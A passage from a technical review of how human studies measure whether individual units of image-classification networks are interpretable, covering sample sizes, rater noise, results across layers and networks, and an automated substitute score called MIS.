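| Answers for the unit | Margin in points |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±25 |
| 30 | ±14 |
| 50 | ±11 |
| 100 | ±8 |
| 250 | ±5 |

For eight correct answers out of ten, the first margin would extend beyond 100%, because the formula is only approximate for small samples. The Wilson interval is better and gives 49% to 94%, which still includes the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who guesses gets eight or more out of ten right about 5.5% of the time. If people had no idea about any of 80 units, four or five units would therefore score 80% or more by luck, and an experimenter could wrongly present them as the interpretable ones.

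Thirty answers are enough to show that people do better than guessing on a unit, since a guesser would get 24 or more right less than once in a thousand tries. They aren't enough to rank units. If one unit has a true accuracy of 80% and another 70%, the margin on the difference between them is ±22 points with 30 answers each. To detect a true difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂ 80% of the time, each side needs roughly

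n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers, which comes to 290 for 80% and 70%.

Estimating the average accuracy of many units takes far fewer answers per unit than estimating the accuracy of each one. Suppose an experimenter can collect 800 answers, and the true accuracies of a layer's units average 80% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

| Design | Margin for each unit | Margin for the layer's average |
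|---|---|---|
| 10 units with 80 answers each | about ±9 | ±10 |
| 80 units with 10 answers each | about ±25 | ±4 |

The second design gives almost no information about any one unit but a much better estimate for the layer, provided the units are a random sample. Collecting more answers per unit cannot make up for testing too few units, because the ten in the first design may happen to be easy.

### Answers that resemble one another

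The margins for a single unit assume that answers are independent, but in a real test they are not. Careful people tend to be right more often in all their trials, most people do well on an easy unit, and nearly everyone who sees a misleading pair of queries gets it wrong.

The margin of error for a unit's average depends on how many different pairs people judge, as well as on how many answers they give. In the covering test, five people judged each of a unit's ten pairs under each condition, which makes 50 answers per condition. Suppose that for one unit people are right 95% of the time on half of all possible pairs and 65% of the time on the other half. The margin is then ±14 points, the same as for 32 independent answers, whereas 50 independent answers would give ±11. If all 50 people had judged the same pair, the margin would have been ±31, wider than if ten people had each judged a different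 pair.

A mixed-effects logistic regression can handle all three kinds of clustering at once. For a comparison of natural with synthetic references, it takes the form

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + (β₁ + d_unit) · natural + a_participant + b_unit + c_pair

where *natural* is 1 for natural references and 0 for synthetic ones. The coefficient *β*₁ is the average advantage of photographs. The terms *a*, *b* and *c* let participants, units and pairs of queries differ in how often they produce correct answers, and the model estimates how widely each of them varies. The term *d* lets photographs help more with some units than with others. An analyst who leaves it out assumes the same benefit for every unit, and will usually be too confident about units outside the test.

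A simpler method is to average each participant's answers and compare the averages. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated their error bars from such averages, and compared the groups in the covering test with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the values in two groups. Using one value per person accounts for clustering by participant but not for the choice of units. A mixed model would account for both, although 18 units is a small sample for estimating how much units vary.

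### Where the 130 participants came from

With a simple comparison, the formula for *n* gives a first idea of the sample size. Clustering complicates the calculation, so Zimmermann and colleagues planned their replication by simulation, using SIMR, a software package for mixed models. The method works like this:

1. Write down a model of the answers, with assumed values for the average accuracy, the effect of the references and the variation between participants and other sources.
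2. Choose a number of participants and let the computer invent a complete set of answers from the model.
3. Analyse the invented data exactly as planned for the real data, and note whether the effect is significant.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The share of significant results is the power.
5. Increase the number of participants until the power is high enough.

The researchers wanted 80% power to detect an effect half as large as the one they found in the laboratory. They expected noisier answers online, so they made cautious assumptions about the variation and the average accuracy. This led them to a sample size of 130 people per condition. Halving the expected effect is sensible because small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it.

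A rough check with the formula gives a similar figure. Detecting a difference half as large as the ten-point gap in Experiment I, 82% versus 87%, takes about 818 independent answers per condition, or 91 people with nine trials each. The simulation gave a larger figure, as expected given its clustered answers and cautious assumptions.

The covering test had 50 people per group, each doing 18 trials. By the same formula, telling 60% from 67% takes about 738 answers, or 41 people per group, so the test was large enough to detect the benefit of having references at all. Telling 67% from 70% takes about 3,755 answers, or 209 people per group. Finding out whether one kind of reference is slightly better than another in this task therefore takes at least four times as many participants as the 2021 study had.

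### Crowd ratings of text explanations

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies sampling, noise and cost in a related task, where a unit's explanation is a short text such as "ground beetle". Raters see the text and 15 images, and select those that contain what the text describes. The researchers then calculate the correlation between these labels and the unit's activations across the whole dataset.

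Earlier studies usually asked people only whether a description fitted the images that activate a unit most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that the description covers. "Animal" would get a perfect score for a unit that responds only to dogs, even though images of other animals don't activate the unit.

Labelling all 50,000 ImageNet validation images three times would cost about $600 for one description. A small random sample can miss a rare concept entirely. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a ground beetle, a random sample of 90 will contain none of them 91% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which picks informative images more often. A program called SigLIP estimates how likely each image is to match the text, and the sampling favours images where this estimate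 and the unit's activation are both far from average. An image that is 50 times as likely to be picked as in a random draw counts for 1/50 as much, so the oversampling does not distort the correlation. In the 2025 experiments, importance sampling reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels.

Raters also make mistakes. When nine people labelled each of 300 images for five units with clear concepts, the error rate was 13%. At that rate, most positive labels for a rare concept would be wrong. One person labelling all 50,000 images would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 beetles but wrongly mark about 6,500 other images.

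The remedy is to combine several ratings with Bayes' rule. Suppose 1% of images contain the concept and two raters both say that an image does. The odds that they are right are (0.01/0.99) × (0.87/0.13)² = 0.45, a probability of 31%, whereas a majority vote would count the image as a certain match. Replacing the flat 1% with SigLIP's estimate for each image reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. With two raters and 90 images, evaluating a description cost $0.72, or $720 for 1,000 descriptions.

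The published version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), changes the design to three raters and 180 images, at about $2.20 per description. It also gives a larger expected error in the correlation, about 20% with SigLIP's estimates and 25% without them, compared with 12% and 16% in the first version. The later figures are the better basis for planning a study. The paper recommends using SigLIP alone when the budget allows fewer than 100 ratings per description, people and SigLIP together for 100 to 1,000, and people alone above that.

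The raters often disagreed despite screening, which required them to be in the United States and to have at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.27 for units in a ResNet-50 and 0.19 for units in a vision transformer. On the clearer concepts used for validation, agreement was 0.40 among the crowd raters and 0.77 among three of the researchers. The descriptions caused some of the disagreement, and one of them read "Undetermined Selectivity".

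### From text labels to images

The method of combining ratings should not be used for prediction tests with images. Raters who judge whether a photograph contains a beetle are reporting a fact about the photograph, so their mistakes are noise to remove. But when a participant has to predict a unit's response from reference images, a mistake may mean that the images failed to explain the unit, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. A majority vote would hide such failures and measure what a group can work out together. Adding SigLIP's estimates would credit the reference images with knowledge that came from SigLIP.

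Prediction tests mostly take their queries from the extremes of the ranking of images by activation, much as the older rating studies used only the top images. An experimenter could instead draw pairs from the whole dataset, pick those with a strongly activating image more often, and weight the answers to correct for this. For example, only 2% of random pairs include an image from the top 1% of the ranking. If such pairs make up half of the trials, each answer about them gets a weight of 0.04 and each other answer a weight of 1.96. The weighted accuracy then estimates how well people would do on random pairs. Since most random pairs differ little in activation, it would be wise to also report accuracy separately for small and large differences.

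SigLIP needs a text to compare with each image, so it can't guide the sampling when the explanation is a set of pictures. *Beyond Top Activations* also tested sampling by activation alone. For 80% of the draw, the probabilities were proportional to the square of the standardised activation, and for the rest they were equal. This was less efficient than sampling with SigLIP but much better than a purely random draw.

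An answer in the covering test costs much more than an image label. Raters earn about a third of a cent per label, because one glance is enough. Participants in the covering test had to study nine references and earned about 11 cents per main trial. At that rate, 30 answers for each of 80 units under two conditions would cost about $520 in pay, before fees, pilots and exclusions.

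## How results vary by layer, unit type and network

Nearly everyone predicts some units correctly, while on others people do no better than guessing, so it makes sense to collect a few answers on each of many units. An experimenter who knew which layers or networks contain the easy units could draw a fairer sample, but so far the evidence shows only a weak relationship between accuracy and layer or network. Accuracy depends much more on the individual unit and on how much the two queries differ in activation.

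### Modules and branches of InceptionV1

Borowski and colleagues split the results of Experiment I by Inception module and by branch. Accuracy was fairly high in most modules and in all four branches, and it was usually higher with natural references than with synthetic ones. Only mixed3a and mixed5b, the lowest and highest modules, seemed slightly harder with both kinds of reference. Synthetic references did not work better in the early modules, although the researchers had expected them to. Accuracy was also high across modules and branches in Experiment II, which sampled every second module.

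The dip at the two ends is based on very few units. Experiment I tested five units from each module, and ten people judged each unit once with each kind of reference. If the units' true accuracies have a standard deviation of only 10 percentage points, the choice of five units alone gives a module's average a margin of error of about ±9 points. Experiment II tested 16 units from each of its five modules, which reduces the margin of error to about ±5 points. These samples are large enough to show that people can predict units throughout the network, but not to rank the modules.

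### Hand-picked units

Publications about feature visualization tend to show units that look good, and critics doubt that these represent the rest. To address this doubt, Borowski and colleagues included nine hand-picked units among the 45 in Experiment I. They took seven from the overview in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. The overview had no suitable units for mixed5a and mixed5b, so they chose one from each of those layers themselves.

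Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units than on the random ones. The difference was not significant with natural references (p = .59) or synthetic ones (p = .18) alone, but it was significant when the researchers combined the two (F(1, 9) = 6.14, p = .035). They concluded that any effect of hand-picking is small.

Even the combined result is weak evidence. It would not be significant after correcting for three tests, which would lower the threshold from .05 to about .017. The test also compares averages for ten participants, so it indicates whether other people would find these nine units easier, but not whether other hand-picked units would be easier. All nine units belong to the pooling branch, whereas the random units come from all four branches, so the branch could have caused the difference.

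The 80 units in Experiment II were chosen at random, and accuracy with synthetic references was still well above 50%. This suggests that people can use feature visualizations for more than just the units that appear in publications.

For the instructions, practice and catch trials of the 2021 covering test, Zimmermann and colleagues looked through 20 sets of images per unit and kept the ones they found easiest. These came from 14 units, with eight in the pooling branch, five in the 1 × 1 branch, one in the 3 × 3 branch and none in the 5 × 5 branch. The list of candidates already contained extra pooling units, so these counts don't establish that pooling units are easier. When a publication shows a single persuasive trial, somebody may have chosen the photographs as well as the unit.

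### What made units easy or hard

Borowski and colleagues also examined the units of Experiment I one by one. When all ten participants answered correctly with both kinds of reference, the images usually showed clear object parts or shapes. For example, the two ends of the ranking contrasted dogs with humans, or round things with angular ones. Some other fairly easy units had a distinctive colour or texture. The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten for five of the units the researchers discuss.

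| Unit | Branch | Synthetic | Natural | What the images were like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed5a, channel 720 | Pooling (hand-picked) | 10 | 10 | Birdlike shapes in the synthetic images |
| mixed4a, channel 486 | Pooling | 8 | 9 | Eyes in both the minimal and the maximal synthetic images |
| mixed3a, channel 189 | 3 × 3 | 7 | 8 | Stripes whose direction is clear only in the photographs |
| mixed4d, channel 451 | 5 × 5 | 4 | 9 | Varied synthetic images that match no common concept |
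| mixed5b, channel 844 | 5 × 5 | 9 | 4 | Varied photographs |

The last two units were the hardest to predict, one with synthetic references and the other with natural ones, but nine people predicted each unit correctly with the other kind of reference. A unit can therefore be easy to predict with one explanation and very hard with another, so a low score does not mean that the unit itself is incomprehensible.

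Each unit's score is based on only ten answers, so some of these scores could be due to luck. If every unit had a true accuracy of 92% with natural references, the chance that at least one of the 45 units would receive four or fewer correct answers is about 0.2%, so channel 844 is almost certainly harder than average with photographs. With synthetic references and a true accuracy of 82%, that chance is about 15%, so channel 451's low score is weaker evidence that it is harder than average.

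From such cases, the researchers suggest that a unit can be hard to predict when its references vary a lot or match no human concept, when the decisive part is very small, such as an eye, or when the references conflict. In one trial for channel 486, the strongly activating query was a frog. Its eyes resembled something in both the minimal and the maximal references, and its earthy colours resembled something in the maximal ones.

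These are impressions formed after the scores were known, and the scores do not always support them. Eight or nine of the ten participants got the supposedly confusing channel 486 right. The researchers say they were often surprised when people chose correctly. In a better test, raters who had not seen the scores would judge how varied or nameable each unit's references are, and the researchers would then check whether those judgements predict how accurately new participants choose.

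### Units in the covering test

The 2021 covering test has 50 answers per unit for each kind of reference, but it includes only 18 units. Zimmermann and colleagues found accuracy close to or just above 50% for most of these units. People did better on a few, such as channel 743 of mixed5a, whose images seem to share a yellow-and-black pattern. They did clearly worse than guessing on channel 430 of mixed3b, whose images have nothing obvious in common. Both units come from the pooling branch, so being in that branch is not enough to make a unit easy to predict.

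Scores well below 50% suggest that people shared a plausible but wrong rule, because guessing would not produce them. For most units, accuracy was similar whichever kind of reference people saw, and when they saw none. Accuracy varied a lot between the ten photographs used for a unit, but some of that variation is noise because there were only five people per photograph in each condition.

The researchers suspected that a pair of queries would be easier if covering one region changed the activation much more than covering the other. They measured this as

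r = (a_high − a_low) / a_original

where *a_high* and *a_low* are the activations for the two covered copies and *a_original* is the activation for the uncovered photograph. For the invented terrier, the values are 3.5, 1.1 and 3.2, so *r* is 0.75. If the two copies had given 3.0 and 2.8 instead, *r* would be only 0.06.

Although all the queries came from the photographs that activate a unit most, *r* varied widely, and accuracy tended to rise with it. The trend was stronger in the pooling branch than in the 3 × 3 branch. Each branch's 90 pairs of queries came from only nine units, one per module, so a single easy unit with large values of *r*, or a hard one with small values, could account for much of the difference between the branches. The general trend is more believable because it appeared in both branches.

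The measure *r* also depends on how widely a unit's response spreads over the image. If a unit responds equally to grass everywhere in a photograph of a lawn, the patch, which covers 16% of the image, removes about 16% of the activation wherever it is placed, and *r* is close to zero. If another unit responds to a single bird, a patch over the bird can remove almost the whole response, and *r* can approach 1. The covering test is therefore harder for units that respond to widespread textures, which are more common in early modules. Experimenters who use this test to compare layers should choose pairs with similar values of *r*. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy may show only that the patch suits one layer better than another.

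### Nine networks

The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether larger or more modern networks have units that people find easier to predict. One reason to expect this is that a larger network has more units, so it may not need to store several features in the same one. The nine networks differ in four ways:

- Size: GoogLeNet, the other name for InceptionV1, has 6.8 million weights, and ConvNeXt-B, a much newer convolutional network, has 89 million.
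- Architecture: DenseNet-201 is deeper than GoogLeNet, WideResNet-50 has wider layers than ResNet-50, and ViT-B is a vision transformer.
- Training data: ResNet-50 and ViT-B learned from about a million ImageNet images. Their "Clip" versions first learned from 400 million images in the LAION collection.
- Adversarial training: one ResNet-50 learned to resist adversarial examples.

For each network, the researchers chose 84 units by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it, because picking from all the units at once would have favoured the later layers of convolutional networks, which usually have more channels. For each unit, they made ten trials and collected three answers to each, all 30 from different people. The references came from the 180 training images that activated the unit most and the 180 that activated it least, and the queries came from the next 20 at each end.

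The experiment needed 63 participants for each network and kind of reference. Each participant completed 40 main trials with feedback, mixed with five catch trials. Of 133,310 responses, 57,310 (43%) were excluded for failing at least one quality check, 10,570 of them only because the person had taken part before. The whole experiment cost about $12,000, including the website's fees.

For each unit, a program searched for the largest weight on the diversity term that still let the synthetic images activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. This procedure treats every network alike and keeps weak activation from putting the synthetic images at a disadvantage. But it also makes the images as varied as the activation requirement allows, which can add irrelevant content.

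With natural exemplars, people's predictions were about 80% accurate for every network, and few of the differences between networks were significant. ConvNeXt and ViT scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but units were no more predictable in the more accurate networks, or in those whose decisions more closely resemble people's.

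People scored lower with synthetic images than with photographs in all seven convolutional networks, and their scores with synthetic images tended to be lower for more accurate classifiers. With synthetic images, they scored significantly higher on the robust ResNet-50 than on any other network except GoogLeNet. The robust ResNet-50 had no comparable advantage with photographs, so adversarial training seems to have made the synthetic images clearer rather than the units easier to understand.

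People were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images for every network. With photographs, their more confident answers were more often right for almost all networks. With synthetic images, this was true for at most two networks.

The tests in the paper do not support the firm ranking on the project's web page, where Zimmermann and colleagues write that GoogLeNet "is still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models". They chose their sample size to detect differences of 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered important in practice. If units vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, as in their pilot study, testing 84 units per network gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.5 points, before any correction for the 36 possible comparisons between networks. The study is good evidence that larger networks or more training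 data do not bring large gains in interpretability, but it could easily have missed a gain of three or four points.

The researchers also sampled different kinds of layer from different networks. The GoogLeNet units came from the ends of its Inception modules, while those in the other convolutional networks came from convolutions, normalization layers and the outputs of whole blocks. The transformer units came only from feedforward layers. GoogLeNet's good score could therefore be partly due to the choice of layers. A fairer comparison would use only block or module outputs from every convolutional network.

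The clicking scores in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* are more recent than the 2023 scores, cover newer networks, and vary more between networks. But they are scores for features from sparse autoencoders, so they do not show whether the individual units of newer networks have become harder to predict.

### Depth in nine networks

Zimmermann and colleagues looked for an effect of depth by correlating the average natural-exemplar score of each layer's units with the layer's position in the network. They also correlated individual units' natural-exemplar scores with their synthetic-image scores. The table gives both as rank correlations, with asterisks marking those significant at the .05 level.

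| Network | Position of layer and accuracy | Natural and synthetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | .28 | .37* |
| DenseNet-201 | .17 | .18 |
| ResNet-50 | .16 | .11 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | .09 | .27* |
| Clip ResNet-50 | .39* | .11 |
| WideResNet-50 | −.16 | .46* |
| ConvNeXt-B | −.09 | .31* |
| ViT-B | .26 | – |
| Clip ViT-B | .64* | – |

Depth made little difference to accuracy in the seven networks without CLIP training. This agrees with the InceptionV1 experiments and is the best-supported result about layers. Mixed3a and mixed5b could still be harder than the modules between them, because the correlation with depth can be close to zero if accuracy rises towards the middle and falls again.

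In the two Clip networks, people did better on later layers. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and earlier ones harder. But Clip networks also learn a different task, matching images with captions instead of sorting them into classes, so the cause could be the captions rather than the number of images.

It is also uncertain how much the Clip networks differ from the ordinary ones. The published significance levels would fit a sample of about 60 layers in each ResNet and 24 in each transformer. With samples of that size, neither the difference between .39 and .16 nor the difference between .64 and .26 would be significant. A trend in later layers of Clip networks is worth testing again with more units per layer.

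Units that are easy to predict with photographs are only somewhat more likely to be easy with synthetic images (right-hand column). Measurement noise hides part of the relationship. With 30 answers per unit, average accuracies of 80% and 65%, and a standard deviation of 15 points in the observed scores, a perfect correlation between the true accuracies would produce an observed correlation of only about .7. The strongest correlation in the table, .46, might therefore reflect a true correlation of about .65, but .11 would still reflect only about .15. This supports what the two 5 × 5 units suggested with far fewer answers, that a unit's score depends on both the unit and the explanation.

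### Convolutions, normalization layers and block outputs

Zimmermann and colleagues sampled several types of layer in their 2023 study but did not publish human scores for each type. Their data would let others compare the types, though the comparison needs some care.

In a ResNet, a normalization layer follows each convolution. Once training has ended, it only multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another:

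s′ = g · s + h

where *s* is the channel's spatial average before normalization and *s′* is the average after it. If *g* is positive, all photographs keep the same order. If *g* is negative, the order reverses, so the maximal and minimal references swap sides. A participant would therefore have the same photographs to compare whether the experimenter tested the convolution's channel or the matching channel of the normalization layer. If the average scores of the two types differed in a ResNet, the likely reason would be that the random draw had picked easier channels for one of them. ConvNeXt uses a kind of normalization that combines information across channels, so this argument does not apply there.

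Block outputs could differ from other units, because the network adds the block's input to the result of its convolutions. But ResNet-50 has only 16 blocks, compared with more than 50 convolutions and about as many normalization layers, so drawing layers with equal probability gives about 11 block outputs among 84 units. With a standard deviation of 15 points between units, the margin of error on the difference between block outputs and other units would be about ±10 points in one network. Combining all four ResNets would reduce it to about ±5 points, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a moderate one.

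Layer type also affects the minimal references. If an experimenter measures a block's output after the ReLU, no value can be negative, and many photographs may tie at zero. The "weakest" nine are then arbitrary and may have nothing in common. Measuring before the ReLU, as Borowski and colleagues did, avoids this.

### Concentrated and sparse activations

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether activations can be used to predict which units people will find easy. They first considered local contrast, which is high when a unit's activation map has sharp peaks. The correlation between contrast and accuracy ranged only from −.24 to .14 across the seven convolutional networks, and most values were slightly negative. This gives little support to the idea that a unit that responds to one spot is easier to understand than one that responds all over the image.

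This is consistent with the argument that widespread responses make the covering test harder. In the 2023 study, people chose between two whole photographs, so they could succeed without knowing where the unit responded. For example, someone who sees grass in all the maximal references can pick the photograph with a lawn.

The researchers also suspected that units which respond to few images would be easier to predict, because they might detect something specific. For each unit, they calculated the share of ImageNet validation images that produced no positive value anywhere in the unit's map. The correlations with accuracy were as follows.

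| Network | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Clip ResNet-50 | .40 | < .01 |
| DenseNet-201 | .34 | < .01 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | .29 | .01 |
| ViT-B | .19 | .09 |
| Clip ViT-B | .17 | .12 |
| GoogLeNet | .13 | .24 |
| ConvNeXt-B | .10 | .36 |
| ResNet-50 | .07 | .26 |
| WideResNet-50 | −.10 | .36 |

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that there is no strong relationship between sparseness and accuracy. That is fair, but eight of the nine correlations are positive and three are clearly significant, which would be surprising if the two were unrelated. The average correlation is .18, so sparseness would account for roughly 3% of the differences in accuracy between units, which is too little to help anyone select easy units.

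The measure may also understate the relationship, because a value below zero means "inactive" only if a ReLU comes next. In a ResNet, the normalization layer shifts a convolution's values before they reach the ReLU, so a negative value may become positive. An experimenter could repeat the analysis with only units whose values go straight into a ReLU.

### Less extreme queries

A score of 80% comes from a task in which people choose between photographs from opposite ends of the ranking. To find out how far people's understanding extends beyond these extremes, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50 with less extreme queries, but kept the references extreme. They took the strongly activating query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and the weakly activating one from the corresponding percentile at the low end.

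They describe the first of these steps as a small change and report that accuracy dropped sharply. With each further step, it fell again. For ResNet-50, they also tried harder queries with synthetic references, and accuracy fell close to 50%. (They published these accuracies as a chart, without printed values.)

The change is small in percentiles but large in ranks. The table assumes about 1.2 million training images and a unit whose activations follow a normal distribution. The last column starts from the 83% for ResNet-50, the only measured result in the table. The rest of the column is calculated with the model behind *d*′, and also assumes that the difference people perceive shrinks in proportion to the gap in activation.

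| Version | Percentiles of the queries | Rank of the stronger query | Gap in standard deviations | Accuracy the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Just inside the references | About 190 | 7.2 | 83% |
| Medium | 99th and 1st | About 12,000 | 4.7 | 73% |
| Hard | 95th and 5th | About 60,000 | 3.3 | 67% |
| Very hard | 85th and 15th | About 180,000 | 2.1 | 61% |

A considerable drop in accuracy is therefore expected because the photographs differ less in activation, so the drop alone does not show that people misunderstood the unit. Even in the "very hard" queries, the photographs differ more in activation than most pairs do, since two random draws from a normal distribution differ by only about 1.1 standard deviations on average. The easy score therefore overstates how well people can predict a unit on everyday images, where accuracy is likely to be much lower than 80%.

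Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder versions were unfair. If a unit responded very strongly to one thing and moderately to another, the references might show only the first and the harder queries only the second. They plotted the activations of 15 random GoogLeNet units and found a single peak with smoothly falling tails and no separate bump for a second kind of response. They concluded that the harder queries probably reflect the same behaviour as the references.

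The plots do not rule out the problem. If a unit responded strongly to cat faces and slightly less strongly to the fronts of cars, with plenty of variation in both, the two groups of activations would overlap and the combined distribution could still have one peak. The researchers also checked a network other than the two they tested. A more direct check would be to show people the photographs near the 95th percentile and ask whether these share anything with the references.

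Nearly all units became harder to predict with less extreme queries, but some scores fell much more than others. A high score in the easy version did not reliably indicate a high score in the harder ones. This is partly luck, because a unit that ranks first on 30 answers has probably benefited from some fortunate guesses, and its score will tend to drop when new people judge it. But it also means that people may not understand the "interpretable units" from the easy version in general.

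By an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this comparison appeared at every level of difficulty. When the researchers repeated the analysis with those 63 alone, accuracy still fell rapidly, so the change of units cannot explain the drop.

### The published responses

Zimmermann and colleagues released their data in July 2023 as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, or IMI. It contains the choice, confidence rating and response time for each of more than 130,000 answers, and the query images and explanations for 767 units. Nine networks with 84 units each would make 756, and the units that changed between levels of difficulty may account for the other 11. About 76,000 answers passed every quality check and form the main dataset. The rest are in a separate part, which would be useful for studying exclusion rules.

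Researchers can test several of the uncertain patterns with the existing data. For example, the 84 GoogLeNet units in the data include roughly nine per module, and combining them with the units from Experiment II would give better estimates for mixed3a and mixed5b. The combined analysis should allow for a different average in each experiment, because one took place in a laboratory and the other online.

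In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues could afford to test only about one in eighty of GoogLeNet's units. They put the total at roughly seven thousand, which apparently includes the 1 × 1 steps inside the modules as well as the 5,488 output channels. Testing every unit with 30 answers each would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They therefore published the data partly so that others could develop automatic measures that agree with human scores.

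## Replacing the participants with a model

Human tests are too expensive to cover every unit of even one network. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaces the participants in test one with a program that measures how similar two pictures look. The resulting Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) closely follows participants' accuracy and takes less than an hour to compute for an average network. But it has the same weaknesses as the test it imitates, and it has been checked with people on only a small part of the networks it has since been used to rank.

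### How the score works

The program gets the same trial as a participant: nine maximal references (the set *E*⁺), nine minimal ones (*E*⁻), a strongly activating query *q*⁺ and a weakly activating query *q*⁻.

1. Measure the similarity *f*(*q*, *e*) between each query and each reference. The researchers use DreamSim, which passes both pictures through several vision networks and takes the cosine similarity of the results. Its developers fine-tuned these networks to match people's judgements of how alike two images look.
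2. Average the nine similarities between a query and each set: *s*(*q*, *E*) = (1/9) Σ *f*(*q*, *e*).
3. Subtract the average for the minimal set from the average for the maximal set: Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻).
4. Turn the difference between the two queries into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

5. Repeat this for 20 trials with different photographs and average the results: MIS = (1/20) Σ *p*.

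The constant *α* determines how much a difference in similarity affects *p*. It is the only number the researchers fitted to human answers, and they used just 5% of the units in the 2023 dataset, which leaves little room for overfitting. They give its value as 0.16, but the program can't be multiplying by it. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the bracket can't exceed 4 and *p* could never rise above 0.65, yet some units score 0.99. Presumably the program divides by 0.16, and the example below does the same.

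Take the invented eye unit again, with the terrier and the noodles as queries.

| Query | Similarity to maximal references | Similarity to minimal references | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Noodles | 0.22 | 0.40 | −0.18 |

The difference is 0.30 − (−0.18) = 0.48. Dividing by 0.16 gives 3, and σ(3) is 0.95, so the program counts this trial as 95% correct.

Rearranging the bracket shows how much each set of references contributes. The terrier is 0.55 − 0.22 = 0.33 more similar to the maximal references than the noodles are, and the noodles are 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 more similar to the minimal references than the terrier is. If the maximal references resembled both queries equally, the remaining 0.15 would still give a probability of 72%, so the score allows for answering by elimination.

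The program can also make the same kind of mistake as people. Suppose one query is a human face with open eyes, which activates the unit, and the other is a sleeping dog, which does not. If Δ is 0.15 for the human face and 0.40 for the dog, *p* is only 17%, because the dog looks more like the other dogs.

### Agreement with human scores

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared MIS with human answers from an earlier study. Zimmermann and colleagues had published those answers in 2023 to encourage automatic measures. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also tried two older similarity programs, LPIPS and DISTS, in place of DreamSim. The table gives the correlations with human accuracy for natural exemplars.

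| Similarity program | Averages per network | Individual units |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | .98 | .80 |
| DISTS | .99 | .70 |
| LPIPS | .98 | about .5 |

For individual units, DreamSim's correlation with human scores is close to the estimated maximum. The researchers simulated human scores based on 30 answers per unit and estimated that chance alone limits the correlation to about .82.

The correlation for networks is less informative than it looks. It covers 14 experimental conditions, because two of the nine networks appear in several settings. All nine networks had human scores of about 80% in the standard task, so much of the spread probably comes from settings with harder queries. Predicting that people do worse on a harder task is easier than ranking networks that are nearly tied. LPIPS does as well as DreamSim on the averages but far worse on individual units, which also suggests that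 the correlation is a weak test.

A new experiment tested MIS more strictly. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, the researchers computed MIS for all the units that people had not yet judged and picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. On Mechanical Turk, 236 participants did the usual task with these units. As predicted, accuracy was highest for the high group and lowest for the low group, with the randomly chosen units from 2023 in between. It was also close to the predicted values.

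The correlation for the new units was .85, but choosing units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to get. The differences between the groups are better evidence, and they show that MIS can identify easy and hard units before anybody has judged them, which neither sparseness nor local contrast could do.

An experimenter can use MIS to plan a human study by testing equal numbers of units with high, middling and low MIS, then weighting each group's results by how common the group is in the layer. This would give a more precise average for the layer than a simple random sample of the same size.

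### What 70 million units looked like

The researchers then computed MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 networks, almost all from a public library called timm. They left out each network's first and last layers and any unit whose activation never changed. They estimate that testing that many units with people would have cost over a billion dollars. At $25,000 for GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units, the total would be closer to $250 million, which is still too expensive to be practical.

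The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored about the same in every network, and most of the difference between the averages came from the worst units. In the networks whose units varied most, the scores formed two groups, one of them just above 0.5. People would presumably do little better than guess on the units in that lower group.

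More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation between −.5 and −.6. For example, GoogLeNet classifies 69% of ImageNet photographs correctly and scores 0.908, while the newer CAFormer-B36 classifies 88% correctly and scores 0.864. The 2023 study had found only that more accurate networks did not score higher. However, accurate networks also tend to be newer and to have different architectures, so the correlation does not show that accuracy itself makes units harder to predict.

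Among layer types, linear layers scored highest, followed by convolutions, batch normalization and layer normalization. The differences were small but statistically significant. The gap between convolutions and batch normalization probably comes from networks that arrange their layers differently from ordinary ResNets. In ordinary ResNets, matching channels in the two layer types rank the photographs in the same order or exactly the opposite one. Reversing the order swaps both the references and the queries, which leaves *p* unchanged, so matching channels must have the same MIS, apart from small differences in how the program assigns photographs to trials.

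The paper also reports that units in deeper and wider layers score higher. The researchers sorted the layers into 30 groups by relative depth, or five by relative width, and correlated the group averages with MIS. The correlations for individual layers, given in an appendix, are much weaker.

| Layer type | Depth, group averages | Depth, individual layers | Width, group averages | Width, individual layers |
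|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and linear | .85 | .38 | .94 | .26 |
| Batch normalization | .77 | .33 | .41 | .06 |
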